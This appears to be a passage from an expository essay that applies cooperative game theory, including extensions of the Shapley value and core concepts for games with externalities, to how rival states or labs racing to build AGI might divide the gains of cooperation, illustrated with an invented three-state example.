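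D cancels out only if the rival is certain to deploy, with the same chance of catastrophe, when the first state holds back. If the rival would also wait, waiting avoids the danger and D matters again. Tan contrasts this result with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose before the race has begun and a large enough risk does make cooperation stable. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms may race for an AGI with a negative expected value. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy that a catastrophe would affect these firms whether or not they took part.

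Tan's formula for the follower also gives a value to a rival's caution. If B and C built safer AGI together than either would alone, and π rose from 80% to 90%, A's expected loss as a follower would fall from 20 to 10.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026, RAND) models the United States and China as players who can sabotage each other. Cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium of the basic game. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and possible pre-emptive strikes make the rivalry worse. Adding shared risks to the game that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. Sabotage gives A another reason to fear a merger, since B and C could combine their attacks as well as their research.

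*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the view that racing is the best choice whatever the other side does, partly because a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. By the same reasoning, how a merger of B and C affects A depends partly on whether they present it as a safety project or as an attempt to overtake A.

### Models with a third player

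None of these two-player models can contain an externality in the sense defined above, because when one player acts alone, the other has nobody to merge with. Each player therefore has a single worth when it acts alone, and a characteristic function is enough to describe the game. The β in Fudenberg and Koh's profit formula measures how much a rival's progress hurts, not how much a merger of rivals hurts.

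| Model | Players | What a rival's success does | What a disaster does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | 2 firms | Lowers profits | Ends all profits |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | 2 firms, with one result that extends to more | Lowers profits | Ends all profits |
| Roussel and colleagues | 2 states | Leaves the loser with 1 − W | Costs each state C |
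| Tan | 2 states | Leaves the loser with a share S | Costs each state D |
| Root | 2 states | Shifts the balance of power | Harms both states |
| Gan | Any number of labs | Lowers the other labs' chance of the prize | Destroys every lab's stake |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Any number of firms | Lowers the other firms' chance of being first | Harms every firm |

Tan argues that the cancellation would hold with any number of players, because the loss from disaster would still appear in every payoff. Based on the 2016 model, Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a pause harder to sustain, but neither claim is about mergers.

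The models by Gan and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues allow three or more players, but their main results concern the number of competitors, and a merger also changes their relative size. If two of three equal labs merge, the third faces a rival with twice its resources. Gan's model can't represent this because its labs are always identical. In the contest models of Skaperdas and Bloch, two of the three players can ally against the third, but unlike the models above, these include no shared disaster.

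*Racing to Ruin* allows a rough calculation that includes both a third player and a disaster. In the paper's model, firms advance their technology until they decide to stop for good, and each sees immediately when another has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh prove that no firm goes beyond a certain ceiling, and they note that the argument extends to more than two firms. In their contest example, a firm's market share depends on how its technology compares with its rivals'. With one set of their numbers, two equal firms stop by the time the hazard rate reaches 0.8. Applying the same formula to three equal firms gives 0.97, because a firm with a smaller share can gain more from its rivals by moving ahead. The chance of a disaster before firms reach the ceiling is 78% with two firms and 85% with three.

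If two of the three firms merged and the merged firm were no stronger than the outsider, the outsider's share would rise from a third to a half and the highest possible risk of disaster would fall, so the externality would probably be positive. In the three-state example, the merged programme is twice as strong as either of its parts, which is enough to make A's chance of winning fall instead of rise.

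## How can the Shapley value be extended to take outsiders into account?

Economists have proposed many ways to compute a Shapley value when a coalition's worth depends on how outsiders group themselves. *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities* (Casajus, Funaki and Huettner, 2025) lists nine works that introduce such values, and none of these has become standard. Most of the proposals first turn the partition function into a characteristic function by assigning each coalition a single worth, then apply the ordinary Shapley formula.

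### From several worths to one

Macho-Stadler and colleagues call this the average approach. Each arrangement of the outsiders gets a weight, and a coalition's worth is the weighted average of what it earns under all of them:

v(S) = the sum, over every partition κ that contains S, of α(S, κ) × w(S, κ)

Here α(S, κ) is the weight of partition κ, and the weights for any one coalition add up to 1.

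In the three-state example, only the single states need such an average, because a pair has just one outsider. Let p be the weight on the case in which the two outsiders merge. A then counts as 40 − 20p, and B and C count as 10 − 2p each. Putting these numbers into the Shapley formula gives

- A's share = 60.67 − 6p
- B's share = C's share = 19.67 + 3p.

For three states, choosing a value of this kind therefore comes down to choosing p.

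### Outsiders who always stay apart

Pham Do and Norde set p to 0. In their version, players enter a room one at a time, and everyone who has not yet entered is on their own. A is therefore worth 40, and B and C are worth 10 each. The resulting shares are 60.67 for A and 19.67 each for B and C, which is the Shapley value of the original characteristic function.

The same value follows from a distinction that de Clippel and Serrano draw in *Marginal Contributions and Externalities in the Value* (2005). Suppose B leaves a coalition with A and joins C. A and B were worth 72 together. A is left with 40 once B becomes independent, and with 20 once B and C have merged. The first drop, of 32, is B's intrinsic contribution to the coalition. The second drop, of 20, is an externality because it comes from the merger. Only the 32 counts towards B's share, so this is called the externality-free value.

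The method is simple, but it ignores the 20 that A earns when B and C merge and the 8 that B or C earns against a merged pair. If A earned nothing when B and C merged, the shares would still be 60.67, 19.67 and 19.67.

### Outsiders who always merge

McQuillin (2008), in *The extended and generalized Shapley value*, goes to the other extreme and sets p to 1. Players again arrive in a random order, but those who have not yet arrived form a single bloc. A coalition's worth is

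v(S) = w(S, {S, everyone else}),

so A counts as 20, and B and C count as 8 each. The six orders now look like this:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 52 | 28 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 28 | 52 |
| B, A, C | 64 | 8 | 28 |
| B, C, A | 80 | 8 | 12 |
| C, A, B | 64 | 28 | 8 |
| C, B, A | 80 | 12 | 8 |
| Average | 54.67 | 22.67 | 22.67 |

The largest change is in the first two rows. B now adds 52 instead of 32 when it joins A, because it brings its own resources and also breaks up the bloc A would otherwise face. Part of B's and C's merged-outsiders value therefore comes from not allying with each other.

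McQuillin concedes that assuming only two blocs seems somewhat ad hoc, and offers another way to reach the same shares. In each period before the game begins, two coalitions chosen at random merge and split the gain equally. As the number of periods grows, the players' expected payoffs approach the merged-outsiders value.

### Averaging over all arrangements

A third option is to give some weight to every arrangement. Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein (2004), in *Sharing the surplus*, propose the weights

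α(S, κ) = the product, over all the outsiders' blocs, of (size of the bloc − 1)! / (number of outsiders)!

A single outsider contributes 0! = 1 to the product, a pair contributes 1! = 1, a bloc of three contributes 2! = 2, and a bloc of four contributes 3! = 6. Two outsiders get a weight of 1/2 for staying apart and 1/2 for merging. Three outsiders have five possible arrangements:

| Arrangement of three outsiders | Calculation | Weight |
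|---|---|---|
| All separate | 0! × 0! × 0! / 3! | 1/6 |
| A pair and a single (three ways) | 1! × 0! / 3! | 1/6 each |
| One bloc | 2! / 3! | 1/3 |

*Random partitions, potential, value, and externalities* (Casajus, Funaki and Huettner, 2024) explains the formula with a story about a restaurant. Guests arrive one at a time and sit at round tables. Each newcomer is equally likely to sit next to any particular seated guest or to start a new table. A fourth guest who finds two people at one table and one at another joins the pair with probability 2/4, joins the single guest with probability 1/4, and sits alone with probability 1/4. Once everyone is seated, the tables represent the outsiders' blocs, and the formula gives the probability of each grouping.

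Newcomers in this process are more likely to join larger groups, so large blocs get more weight than one might expect. With k outsiders, the chance that they all end up in one bloc is 1/k, while the chance that they all stay separate is 1/k!. For nine outsiders, these chances are 1 in 9 and 1 in 362,880. Any two outsiders have a 50% chance of ending up together, however many others there are.

In the three-state example, p is 1/2. A counts as 30, and B and C count as 9 each, so the Shapley formula gives A

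30/3 + 63/6 + 63/6 + 80/3 = 57.67

and gives B and C 21.17 each. With three players this averaging value always lies exactly halfway between the externality-free and merged-outsiders values. With four or more it need not, because the outsiders can also form some blocs without all joining the same one.

### Other weights

Albizuri, Arin and Rubio (2005) give every arrangement of the outsiders the same weight. Two outsiders have only two arrangements, so in a three-player game each arrangement again gets a weight of one half, and the shares are the same as under the averaging value. Hu and Yang (2010) treat all partitions of all the players, including the coalition's own members, as equally likely. Three states have five partitions, and B and C are in the same coalition in two of them, so p is 2/5. This gives A 58.27, and B and C 20.87 each.

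These methods diverge more once there is a fourth state. Suppose that a state D also has 1 unit of computing resources and, to keep the arithmetic short, that no race ends in disaster. A's worth is then just its chance of winning multiplied by 100:

| Arrangement of B, C and D | A's worth | Averaging weight | Equal weight | Hu and Yang's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 57.1 | 1/6 | 1/5 | 4/15 |
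| A pair and a single (three ways) | 44.4 | 1/6 each | 1/5 each | 3/15 each |
| One bloc | 30.8 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 2/15 |
| A's average worth | | 42.0 | 44.2 | 46.0 |

Skibski (2019) observes in *Complexity of Computing the Shapley Value in Games with Externalities* that Hu and Yang's weights favour partitions with many coalitions, while the averaging weights favour partitions with large coalitions. The difference grows with the number of states. In a ten-state game, a state on its own faces nine outsiders, who can organise themselves in 21,147 ways. Equal weights give a single bloc of all nine a weight of 1/21,147, while the averaging weights give it 1/9. Someone who thinks that outsiders tend to unite against a leader therefore has a practical reason to avoid equal weights, even though equal weights sound like the most neutral choice.

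The externality-free and merged-outsiders values also require less information than the methods that average over all arrangements, because they need only one worth for each coalition rather than one for every embedded coalition.

### States that leave in random order

In *The Shapley Axiomatization for Values in Partition Function Games*, Skibski, Michalak and Wooldridge (2018) describe most of these values using a single process, which is the reverse of Shapley's. All players start in the full coalition and leave in a random order. Each player who leaves either joins a group outside or starts a new one, and its contribution is how much its departure lowers the worth of those who remain.

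Suppose that C leaves first, then B, then A. C's departure lowers the worth from 100 to 72, so C's contribution is 28. B's contribution is then 32 if it stays apart from C and 52 if it joins C. A leaves last and its contribution is whatever is left. The values differ only in how likely B is to join C:

- If departing players always start a new group, the result is the externality-free value.
- If they always join the group that is already outside, it is the merged-outsiders value.
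- If they join each group with a probability proportional to its size, with a new group counting as size 1, it is the averaging value.
- If they are equally likely to join any existing group or start a new one, it is a value that Bolger proposed in 1989.

Bolger's value agrees with the averaging value in the three-state example because B either joins one other state or stands alone, and both methods make these equally likely. With more players, the two values differ. If a state leaves a coalition and the only outsiders are a pair, it joins them with probability 1/2 under Bolger's rule and 2/3 under the averaging rule. Bolger's value also no longer fits the two-step method. Macho-Stadler and colleagues show in *Sharing the surplus* that no set of weights on the outsiders' arrangements reproduces it in general.

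Skibski and colleagues also use this story to estimate a value, by averaging contributions over random orders of departure and random groupings. For 15 players, they estimate that an exact calculation would take almost four hours, whereas their method takes less than seven seconds with a target error of 0.1.

### Myerson's value

The oldest extension is also the most unusual. Myerson (1977), in *Values of games in partition function form*, adapted Shapley's axioms directly to partition functions, without first reducing them to one worth per coalition. The resulting formula is

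Share of player i = the sum, over every embedded coalition (S, κ), of (−1)^(k − 1) × (k − 1)! × (1/n − R) × w(S, κ)

Here n is the number of players and k is the number of coalitions in κ. R is the sum of 1/((k − 1)(n − t)) over every coalition T in κ, other than S, that does not contain i, where t is the number of members of T.

Take A's worth of 40 when all three states are separate. There are three coalitions, so the factor in front is (−1)² × 2! = 2. Neither B nor C contains A, and each adds 1/(2 × 2) = 1/4 to R, which makes R equal to 1/2. The multiplier is therefore 2 × (1/3 − 1/2) = −1/3. Doing the same for all ten embedded coalitions gives A's and B's shares:

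| Embedded coalition | Worth | Multiplier for A | Adds to A's share | Multiplier for B | Adds to B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C together | 100 | 1/3 | 33.33 | 1/3 | 33.33 |
| AB, facing C | 72 | 1/6 | 12.00 | 1/6 | 12.00 |
| AC, facing B | 72 | 1/6 | 12.00 | −1/3 | −24.00 |
| BC, facing A | 20 | −1/3 | −6.67 | 1/6 | 3.33 |
| A, facing BC | 20 | 2/3 | 13.33 | −1/3 | −6.67 |
| B, facing AC | 8 | −1/3 | −2.67 | 2/3 | 5.33 |
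| C, facing AB | 8 | −1/3 | −2.67 | −1/3 | −2.67 |
| A, facing B and C separately | 40 | −1/3 | −13.33 | 1/6 | 6.67 |
| B, facing A and C separately | 10 | 1/6 | 1.67 | −1/3 | −3.33 |
| C, facing A and B separately | 10 | 1/6 | 1.67 | 1/6 | 1.67 |
| Total | | | 48.67 | | 25.67 |

C's share is also 25.67, by symmetry. A gets less than half of the prize, and less than under any of the other values.

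The reason is the negative multiplier on A's 40. If A could earn 43 instead of 40 against two separate rivals, its share would fall by 1. It is hard to justify giving a player less because it has become stronger, and later authors have criticised the value for this.

In a three-player game, Myerson's value equals the Shapley value with a weight of 2 on the outsiders merging and −1 on their staying apart. A on its own then counts as 2 × 20 − 40 = 0, and B and C count as 2 × 8 − 10 = 6 each. The weights add up to 1, but the result isn't an ordinary average, since A can never earn less than 20. In effect, the formula starts from A's 40 and subtracts twice the 20 that A loses when B and C merge. This equivalence fails in larger games. Macho-Stadler and colleagues prove that Myerson's value, like Bolger's, doesn't in general correspond to any set of weights.

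### Who gains from which assumption?

| Value | Weight on a merger of outsiders (p) | A alone counts as | B or C alone counts as | A's share | B's and C's shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Externality-free | 0 | 40 | 10 | 60.67 | 19.67 each |
| Hu and Yang | 2/5 | 32 | 9.2 | 58.27 | 20.87 each |
| Averaging; Albizuri, Arin and Rubio; Bolger | 1/2 | 30 | 9 | 57.67 | 21.17 each |
| Merged-outsiders | 1 | 20 | 8 | 54.67 | 22.67 each |
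| Myerson | 2 | 0 | 6 | 48.67 | 25.67 each |

A's share varies by 12 points out of 100, although the states, their resources and the worths of all ten embedded coalitions are the same in every row. Myerson's value alone accounts for half of that range. Among the values that use weights between 0 and 1, the range is 6 points.

B and C gain from a higher p even though it lowers their own worths too. The Shapley value depends on how a state's position compares with the others'. For three players, when p rises from 0 to 1,

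change in a state's share = −½ × (its own loss when the others merge − the average of the three states' losses).

A loses 20 when B and C merge, while B and C each lose 2 when the other two states merge. The average loss is 8. A's loss is 12 above the average, so its share falls by half of that, or 6. B's and C's losses are each 6 below the average, so their shares each rise by 3. If all three states lost the same amount, however large, all the values in the table would give the same shares.

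An example from Skibski's *Steady Marginality* shows the same effect among players who are closer in strength. Three players divide 10. Players 1 and 2 each lose 2 when the other two players merge, while player 3 loses 1. Moving from the externality-free value to the merged-outsiders value lowers player 1's share from 4.33 to 4.17 and player 2's from 2.33 to 2.17. It raises player 3's share from 3.33 to 3.67, because player 3 loses the least when the others merge.

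A leading state would therefore want to base the division on a world in which its rivals stay divided, and the smaller states would want to base it on one in which they unite. These preferences reverse if a merger of B and C makes the race much safer. In the variant where an even two-way race is 90% safe, A gets 52.33 under the externality-free value and 54.67 under the merged-outsiders value. If each state instead loses 20 in a disaster, a merger of B and C would hurt A even more, and A's share is 8.67 lower under the merged-outsiders value than under the externality-free value, rather than 6 lower.

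The problem also arises for other division rules. Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein (2018), in *Values for environments with externalities*, extend several of them by the same averaging method. One gives each player its own worth plus an equal share of what is left. In the three-state example, this rule gives A 53.33 if outsiders stay apart and 41.33 if they merge, a difference of 12 points even though no weights are negative. The rule that starts from the loss to the project if a state left gives A 68 in both cases, because it uses only the worths of pairs and of the full coalition. The Shapley value is halfway between the two, so it differs by 6 points between the cases.

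Macho-Stadler and colleagues also applied the averaging value to Eyckmans and Tulkens's estimates of the gains from climate agreements, which cover six regions and all 203 ways of dividing them into coalitions. In this game the externalities are positive. If China, the former Soviet Union and the rest of the world form a bloc, they gain only 0.30, while a coalition of the United States, Japan and the European Union gains 0.91 without doing anything. These gains are small next to the 338.06 that the six regions earn separately, but a worldwide agreement would add only 1.77 to that total. The averaging value gives the largest share of the 1.77, about 0.5, to the rest of the world and the smallest, 0.14, to the former Soviet Union.

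The weights in these values don't depend on whether the outsiders have any reason to merge. In the three-state example, A and C gain 22 by merging against B, while B and C gain nothing by merging against A, yet the averaging value treats both mergers as equally likely. Suppose instead that each single state expects the other two to merge only if they would gain by it. B and C would then be worth 8 each alone, A would be worth 40 alone, and the Shapley formula would give A 61.33, more than A gets under any value in the table. B and C would lose nothing by merging anyway, and if they did, A would get 54.67.

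## Which extension of the Shapley value is best justified?

Shapley's axioms leave only one way to divide the gains in a game without externalities but many in a game with them, so A's share can be anything from 48.67 to 60.67 depending on the value one picks. Most of the axioms carry over easily, including efficiency, additivity and symmetry, which means that shares don't depend on the players' names. The null player axiom, which gives nothing to a player who contributes nothing, is harder to extend.

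### What counts as contributing nothing?

Suppose we replace C with a state that has no AI programme of its own but is good at sabotage. Again with invented numbers, A is worth 60 on its own, B is worth 20 and C is worth nothing. A and B are worth 100 together, with or without C. C adds nothing by joining either A or B. But if C joins B, it sabotages A's programme, and A's worth drops from 60 to 50.

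Pham Do and Norde would count C as a null player, because it adds nothing to any coalition it joins after being on its own. The externality-free value therefore gives C nothing, A 70 and B 30. Macho-Stadler and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a player is null only if its moves between coalitions never change any coalition's worth. C doesn't meet that definition, because A is better off with C on A's side than on B's. The null-player axiom then allows C a share, and the merged-outsiders value gives it 1.67. C gets this for not helping B, which one could see as either fair compensation for staying neutral or extortion.

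Skibski and colleagues show that once a player's contribution is defined, Shapley's four axioms determine exactly one value. They define it as a weighted average of what a coalition loses when the player leaves, taken over all the places the player could go. The weights must not be negative or depend on the players' names. Choosing among the resulting values therefore means deciding where a departing state is likely to go. For example, B's contribution to A ranges from 32 to 52, depending on how likely B is to join C.

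### Counting only a state's own contribution

A's side loses 52 when B leaves it for C. De Clippel and Serrano count only 32 of this as B's own contribution, because the other 20 comes from the merger of B and C. They prove that the externality-free value is the only one that is efficient and anonymous and bases each player's share only on that player's own contributions.

The proof is easiest to follow with three players. It shows that A's share can't depend on the 20 A earns when B and C merge. The last condition alone doesn't rule this out, because the 20 is A's contribution to the coalition that consists only of itself. But the condition does prevent B's and C's shares from depending on the 20. B contributes 28 to the full coalition, 32 to a partnership with A, 10 to a partnership with C, and either 10 or 8 when it is alone. None of these numbers changes if we raise A's 20 to 40, so B's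 share stays the same, and so does C's. The shares must still add up to 100, so A's share can't change either.

In the same way, we can raise the 8 that B or C earns against a merged pair to 10 without changing any shares. The game then has no externalities. H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the ordinary Shapley value meets the three conditions in such games, so the shares must be 60.67, 19.67 and 19.67. With four players the elimination takes more steps. The last condition alone lets a player's share depend on fifteen numbers, and the three conditions together reduce these to eight.

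De Clippel and Serrano also derive this value from additivity and a null player axiom, but they prefer the first proof. They think a limit on what information may affect a share is easier to justify than a particular kind of formula.

A principle Myerson proposed in 1980 leads to the same shares. It requires that, for any two members of a coalition, each would lose the same amount if the other left. Suppose a state that leaves always stays on its own. If B left, A and C would have 72 to divide, of which A would get 51 and C 21. If A left, B and C would get 10 each. A would therefore lose 60.67 − 51 = 9.67 from B's departure, and B would lose 19.67 − 10 = 9.67 from A's.

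When states negotiate a treaty under a rule based on own contributions, B can't increase its share by threatening to join C. The rule also gives no state a reason to acquire the ability to harm others just to be paid not to use it. B and C could reply that the treaty protects A from a merged rival and that A pays nothing for this protection.

Skibski questions how de Clippel and Serrano divide the loss. They assume that a player first becomes independent and may then join another coalition. Skibski reverses the order: the player first joins an existing coalition and may then leave it to start its own. B's contribution to A is then the full 52, and if B later became independent, that would be a separate event that gives A back 20. He combines this definition of a contribution with efficiency, symmetry and linearity to obtain the merged-outsiders value. He considers the definition more suitable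 where new coalitions rarely form, as with political parties or large oil companies. AGI could be similar if only a few programmes can afford the necessary computing resources.

De Clippel and Serrano call the externality-free value a "natural reference point", but they don't recommend it as the final answer. They say that an analysis based on it alone would be undesirable when there are externalities, so they also ask how far from it a reasonable division could be.

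### How far can externalities move the shares?

To answer this, de Clippel and Serrano replace the condition about own contributions with monotonicity. This requires a player's share to be at least as large in one game as in another if every coalition the player could leave would lose at least as much in the first game, wherever the player went.

In a 2005 working paper, de Clippel and Serrano use this condition to set limits on each player's share. The lower limit is the player's Shapley value under the most pessimistic assumptions about outsiders, and the upper limit is its Shapley value under the most optimistic ones. In A's worst case, it earns 20 alone while B and C earn 10 each, which gives a lower limit of 54. In its best case, it earns 40 alone while B and C earn 8 each, which gives an upper limit of 61.33. B and C each have a lower limit of 19 and an upper limit of 23.33.

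These limits apply to every rule that is efficient, anonymous and monotonic, but they are wider than necessary. In a 2007 version of the paper, de Clippel and Serrano prove that all such rules agree when every player's externalities are the same. They illustrate this with three players who can produce a public good. All three earn 24 together, while the pairs earn 12, 13 and 14. A single player earns 9 if the other two cooperate and nothing if they don't. The 2005 method only narrows player 1's share to between 4.5 and 10.5. But because every player gains the same 9 when the other two cooperate, the 2007 result fixes the shares at 7.5, 8 and 8.5.

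This result also gives narrower limits when externalities differ. Let e be the change in a player's worth when the other two merge. For three players i, j and k, the limits for i are

Lower limit = externality-free share + [min(0, e_i − e_j) + min(0, e_i − e_k)] / 6

Upper limit = externality-free share + [max(0, e_i − e_j) + max(0, e_i − e_k)] / 6.

In the three-state example, e is −20 for A and −2 for B and C:

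| | 2005 limits | 2007 limits |
|---|---|---|
| A's share | 54 to 61.33 | 54.67 to 60.67 |
| B's and C's shares | 19 to 23.33 each | 19.67 to 22.67 each |

If A earned 22 against separate rivals instead of 40, and still 20 against a merged pair, every state would lose 2 when the others merged, and all the rules would have to give A 54.67. In the actual game A's contributions are at least as large, so its share must be at least 54.67.

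The 2007 limits are exactly the shares under the externality-free and merged-outsiders values. Externalities can therefore lower A's share by up to 6 points but can't raise it. In the published version of the paper (2008), de Clippel and Serrano describe such limits as fixing the direction and maximum size of transfers between players, and they compare these transfers to Pigouvian taxes. A Pigouvian tax, such as one on pollution, makes people pay for the harm they do to others. Here any transfer goes the other way, from A, which would suffer most from a merger, to the states that could merge against it.

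Myerson's value gives A only 48.67, which is outside both sets of limits. It also violates monotonicity, because A's share falls when its worth against separate rivals rises, even though that rise increases one of A's contributions and reduces none. A would therefore benefit from convincing the other states that it would do badly on its own.

McQuillin gives another example of the same fault. Three players jointly earn 1 if they all cooperate and nothing otherwise, except that player b loses 1 if all three stay separate. Myerson's value gives b two thirds of the gain and the others one sixth each. It is hard to see why having more to lose should entitle b to a larger share.

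### Treating united and divided rivals alike

Monotonicity leaves a 6-point range for A, with the averaging value in the middle. Macho-Stadler and colleagues derive this value from efficiency, linearity, their version of the null player axiom, and two new axioms.

Strong symmetry matters only when there are at least four players. Suppose that A can earn something alone only when C and D merge and B stays apart. The axiom then requires B, C and D to get equal shares, because A's gain depends on where each of them is. One might object that C and D had to sign a treaty, whereas B only had to stay out of it. But accepting the axiom justifies the two-step method of averaging a coalition's worths and then applying a formula for ordinary games. Macho-Stadler and colleagues prove that an efficient, linear value satisfies strong symmetry exactly when it can be calculated in this way from a symmetric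 rule for ordinary games.

The similar influence axiom then sets the weights. Consider two games in which the three states together earn 1. In one game A can also earn 1 alone, but only if B and C merge, and in the other only if they stay apart. No other coalition earns anything. The axiom requires B's share to be the same in both games, and C's too. The values divide these games very differently:

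| Value | A's share if it needs B and C to merge | A's share if it needs them to stay apart |
|---|---|---|
| Externality-free | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Averaging | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Merged-outsiders | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Myerson | 1 | 0 |

In both games, B and C can give A its 1 or withhold it, so there is some sense in treating the games alike. But states have separate programmes by default, while merging them takes a treaty, shared secrets and years of work. Negotiators who think B and C are unlikely to merge would have little reason to accept the axiom.

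Some weights are worse than others, although the usual objection to averages is that the choice of weights is arbitrary. Suppose a state D has no AI programme and its alliances affect nobody. If every arrangement of the outsiders gets equal weight, as Albizuri, Arin and Rubio propose, adding D to the three-state example raises the average worth of A alone from 30 to 32, because B and C are together in only two of the five arrangements of B, C and D.

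A and D together still average 30, so D seems to lower A's worth by 2 points when it joins A. It seems to lower B's and C's by 0.2 each in the same way. D's share comes to −0.2, so a state with no influence on anything would have to give up points to take part. McQuillin raises a related objection to Bolger's value, under which adding such a state changes the other states' shares. The averaging value avoids both problems, since D gets nothing and the others' shares stay the same.

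Casajus and colleagues offer a fuller reply to the charge of arbitrariness. They sum up a game in a single number, the total that all coalitions can expect to earn if the players form blocs at random. A player's share is the amount by which this number falls when the player is removed. With the restaurant process behind the averaging weights, all three states end up together with probability 1/3, and each of the other four partitions has probability 1/6. The expected total is

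100/3 + (80 + 80 + 40 + 60)/6 = 76.67.

Without A, the states B and C are equally likely to merge and earn 20 or to stay apart and earn 9 each, so their expected total is 19. The difference, 57.67, is A's share under the averaging value.

With four or more players, other random processes also reproduce the ordinary Shapley value when there are no externalities. Casajus and colleagues prove that only the restaurant process still gives nothing to players without influence when there are externalities. It is also the only one that satisfies monotonicity. So the weights follow from a general requirement, but only if we want shares to come from a summary number of this kind. The externality-free and merged-outsiders values also give nothing to players without influence, but they don't come from such a number.

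The case for averaging also depends on linearity, which is hard to defend as a matter of fairness. De Clippel and Serrano construct a rule that isn't additive but meets the other axioms behind the averaging value, including strong symmetry and similar influence. Without linearity, then, the averaging value is not the only rule that satisfies the axioms.

### Dividing the gains twice

McQuillin asks what happens when a rule is applied to its own results. He first extends each value to negotiations in which some players have already merged, by treating every bloc as a single player. If B and C have merged, their bloc and A are worth 20 each, so the two sides split the remaining 60 equally and get 50 each. If A and B have merged, they get 82 and C gets 18.

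These results form a new partition function, to which we can apply the same rule again. McQuillin's recursion axiom requires the shares to stay the same. Here is what happens to A's share:

| Value | First time | Second time | Third time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Externality-free | 60.67 | 57.67 | 56.17 |
| Averaging | 57.67 | 55.42 | 54.85 |
| Merged-outsiders | 54.67 | 54.67 | 54.67 |
| Myerson | 48.67 | 57.67 | 53.17 |

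Only the merged-outsiders value stays the same when it is reapplied to its own results, and the others move closer to it with each repetition. McQuillin proves that this happens in every game for a broad class of values, including these three. He argues that a rule hasn't really solved the problem if reapplying it changes the answer.

For states, recursion would matter if a treaty provided for regular reviews and everyone expected each review to use the same formula. Under the externality-free value, B and C would have reason to ask for a review before the treaty took effect, and A would have reason to refuse. If the states intend to apply the formula only once, the axiom is much less compelling. The result also depends on treating a merged B and C as one player with the same claim to the surplus as A, and the two governments might well insist on being counted separately.

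Another objection to the merged-outsiders value is that it ignores most of the partition function. In the three-state example, it makes no use of the 40, 10 and 10 that the states earn when all three compete separately. If they are competing separately when talks begin, the formula leaves out the situation the negotiators know best. The externality-free value uses those figures but ignores what single states earn against a merged pair.

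McQuillin accepts that the missing information may matter for other questions. He replies that he didn't choose to leave it out, since none of his axioms refers to the number of blocs. He also accepts that his theorem can be read less favourably, as proof that no rule can satisfy all of his axioms and still use all the information in the partition function.

### Where could a departing state go?

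These arguments count heavily against Myerson's value and equal weights, but they don't settle the choice among the other three. That choice depends largely on what a state could do if it left, which is determined partly by the facts and partly by the treaty's terms.

Suppose the treaty barred a departing member from sharing chips or research with a rival project, and the other members could enforce this. B could then leave A but couldn't take its resources to C, so 32 would be a fair measure of B's contribution and the case for the externality-free value would be strong. If no such rule were enforceable, and B and C were each too small to keep a programme going alone, B would have to join C or give up. B's contribution would then be closer to 52, as the merged-outsiders value assumes.

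The averaging value suits negotiators who can't tell which of these cases they are in. It gives three states equal chances because the negotiators lack information, so better information should replace those chances. If intelligence agencies put the chance of a merger between B and C at 20%, and the same chance applied to the other pairs, A's share would be 59.47. Giving each pair its own probability is difficult to reconcile with anonymity, because a rule that treats B and C as more likely partners than A and C no longer ignores the players' names.

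Governments that already know the numbers can also see which axiom would give them the most. A would call a payment for B's neutrality blackmail, and B and C would call A's 60.67 a refusal to pay for protection. They might agree on a formula more easily before they know which of them will be in A's position.

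## Is there a division of the gains that no group of members would leave?

A division belongs to the core if no group of members could do better by leaving. With externalities, a group's earnings after leaving depend on how the remaining members organise, so each assumption about their response defines its own core.

In the three-state example, the conjecture makes little difference. If each state expects the other two to separate when it leaves, A demands at least 40, and B and C at least 10 each. If each expects the other two to stay together, A's demand falls to 20 and B's and C's to 8 each. Either way, A's share can be anything from 44 to 80, because the pairs' worths set those limits and are the same under every conjecture. The second conjecture only adds divisions in which B or C gets less than 10, such as 80 for A, 12 for B and 8 for C. If A were a stronger lone competitor, though,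 whether any stable division exists could depend on the conjecture.

### What might the remaining members do?

The most pessimistic conjecture is that the outsiders will do whatever hurts the departing group most, even if they also hurt themselves. *The risk-based core for cooperative games with uncertainty* (Kóczy, 2019) traces this idea to von Neumann and Morgenstern. Under the alpha version, a group counts only on what it can guarantee itself before it knows what the outsiders will do, while under the beta version it counts on what it could get if it saw their choice first. The two versions are the same in a partition function, because the outsiders choose only how to group themselves and the departing group has nothing left to choose. Critics usually object that both versions rely on threats that no sensible outsider would carry out.

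Two other conjectures each assume a particular response to a group's departure. Under the gamma conjecture, the remaining members each act alone. Chander and Tulkens built a core on this assumption in 1997. Under the delta conjecture, which Maskin used in 2003, the remaining members form a single bloc. The Greek letters go back to Hart and Kurz, who asked whether a departing group's former partners would stay together. When a group leaves the full coalition, everyone else is a former partner, so staying together means forming one bloc.

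Under the recursive conjecture, a group that leaves expects the remaining players to respond in their own interest, by settling on an outcome in the core of the smaller game they now face. Finding that core may require finding the core of an even smaller game, and so on down to a single player, who has nothing to decide. Huang and Sjöström (2010), in *The Recursive Core for Non-Superadditive Games*, recommend this approach because it rules out threats that are not credible.

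With negative externalities, a group expects to gain the most from leaving if it believes the remaining players will scatter, and the least if it believes they will form a single bloc. The more a group expects to get by leaving, the more it demands to stay, so fewer divisions satisfy everyone. The gamma core, which assumes scattering, is therefore the smallest, and the delta core, which assumes a single bloc, is the largest. The cores for all other beliefs lie in between. With positive externalities, the order is reversed.

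### A leader that expects too much

Suppose that A does much better against separate rivals than in the original example, and that B and C gain by merging. These numbers, too, are invented:

| Who works together | Worths |
|---|---|
| Nobody | A 70, B 10, C 10 |
| A and B, against C | AB 80, C 8 |
| A and C, against B | AC 80, B 8 |
| B and C, against A | A 20, BC 36 |
| All three | ABC 100 |

This game is superadditive, its externalities are all negative, and the states earn the most when all three work together.

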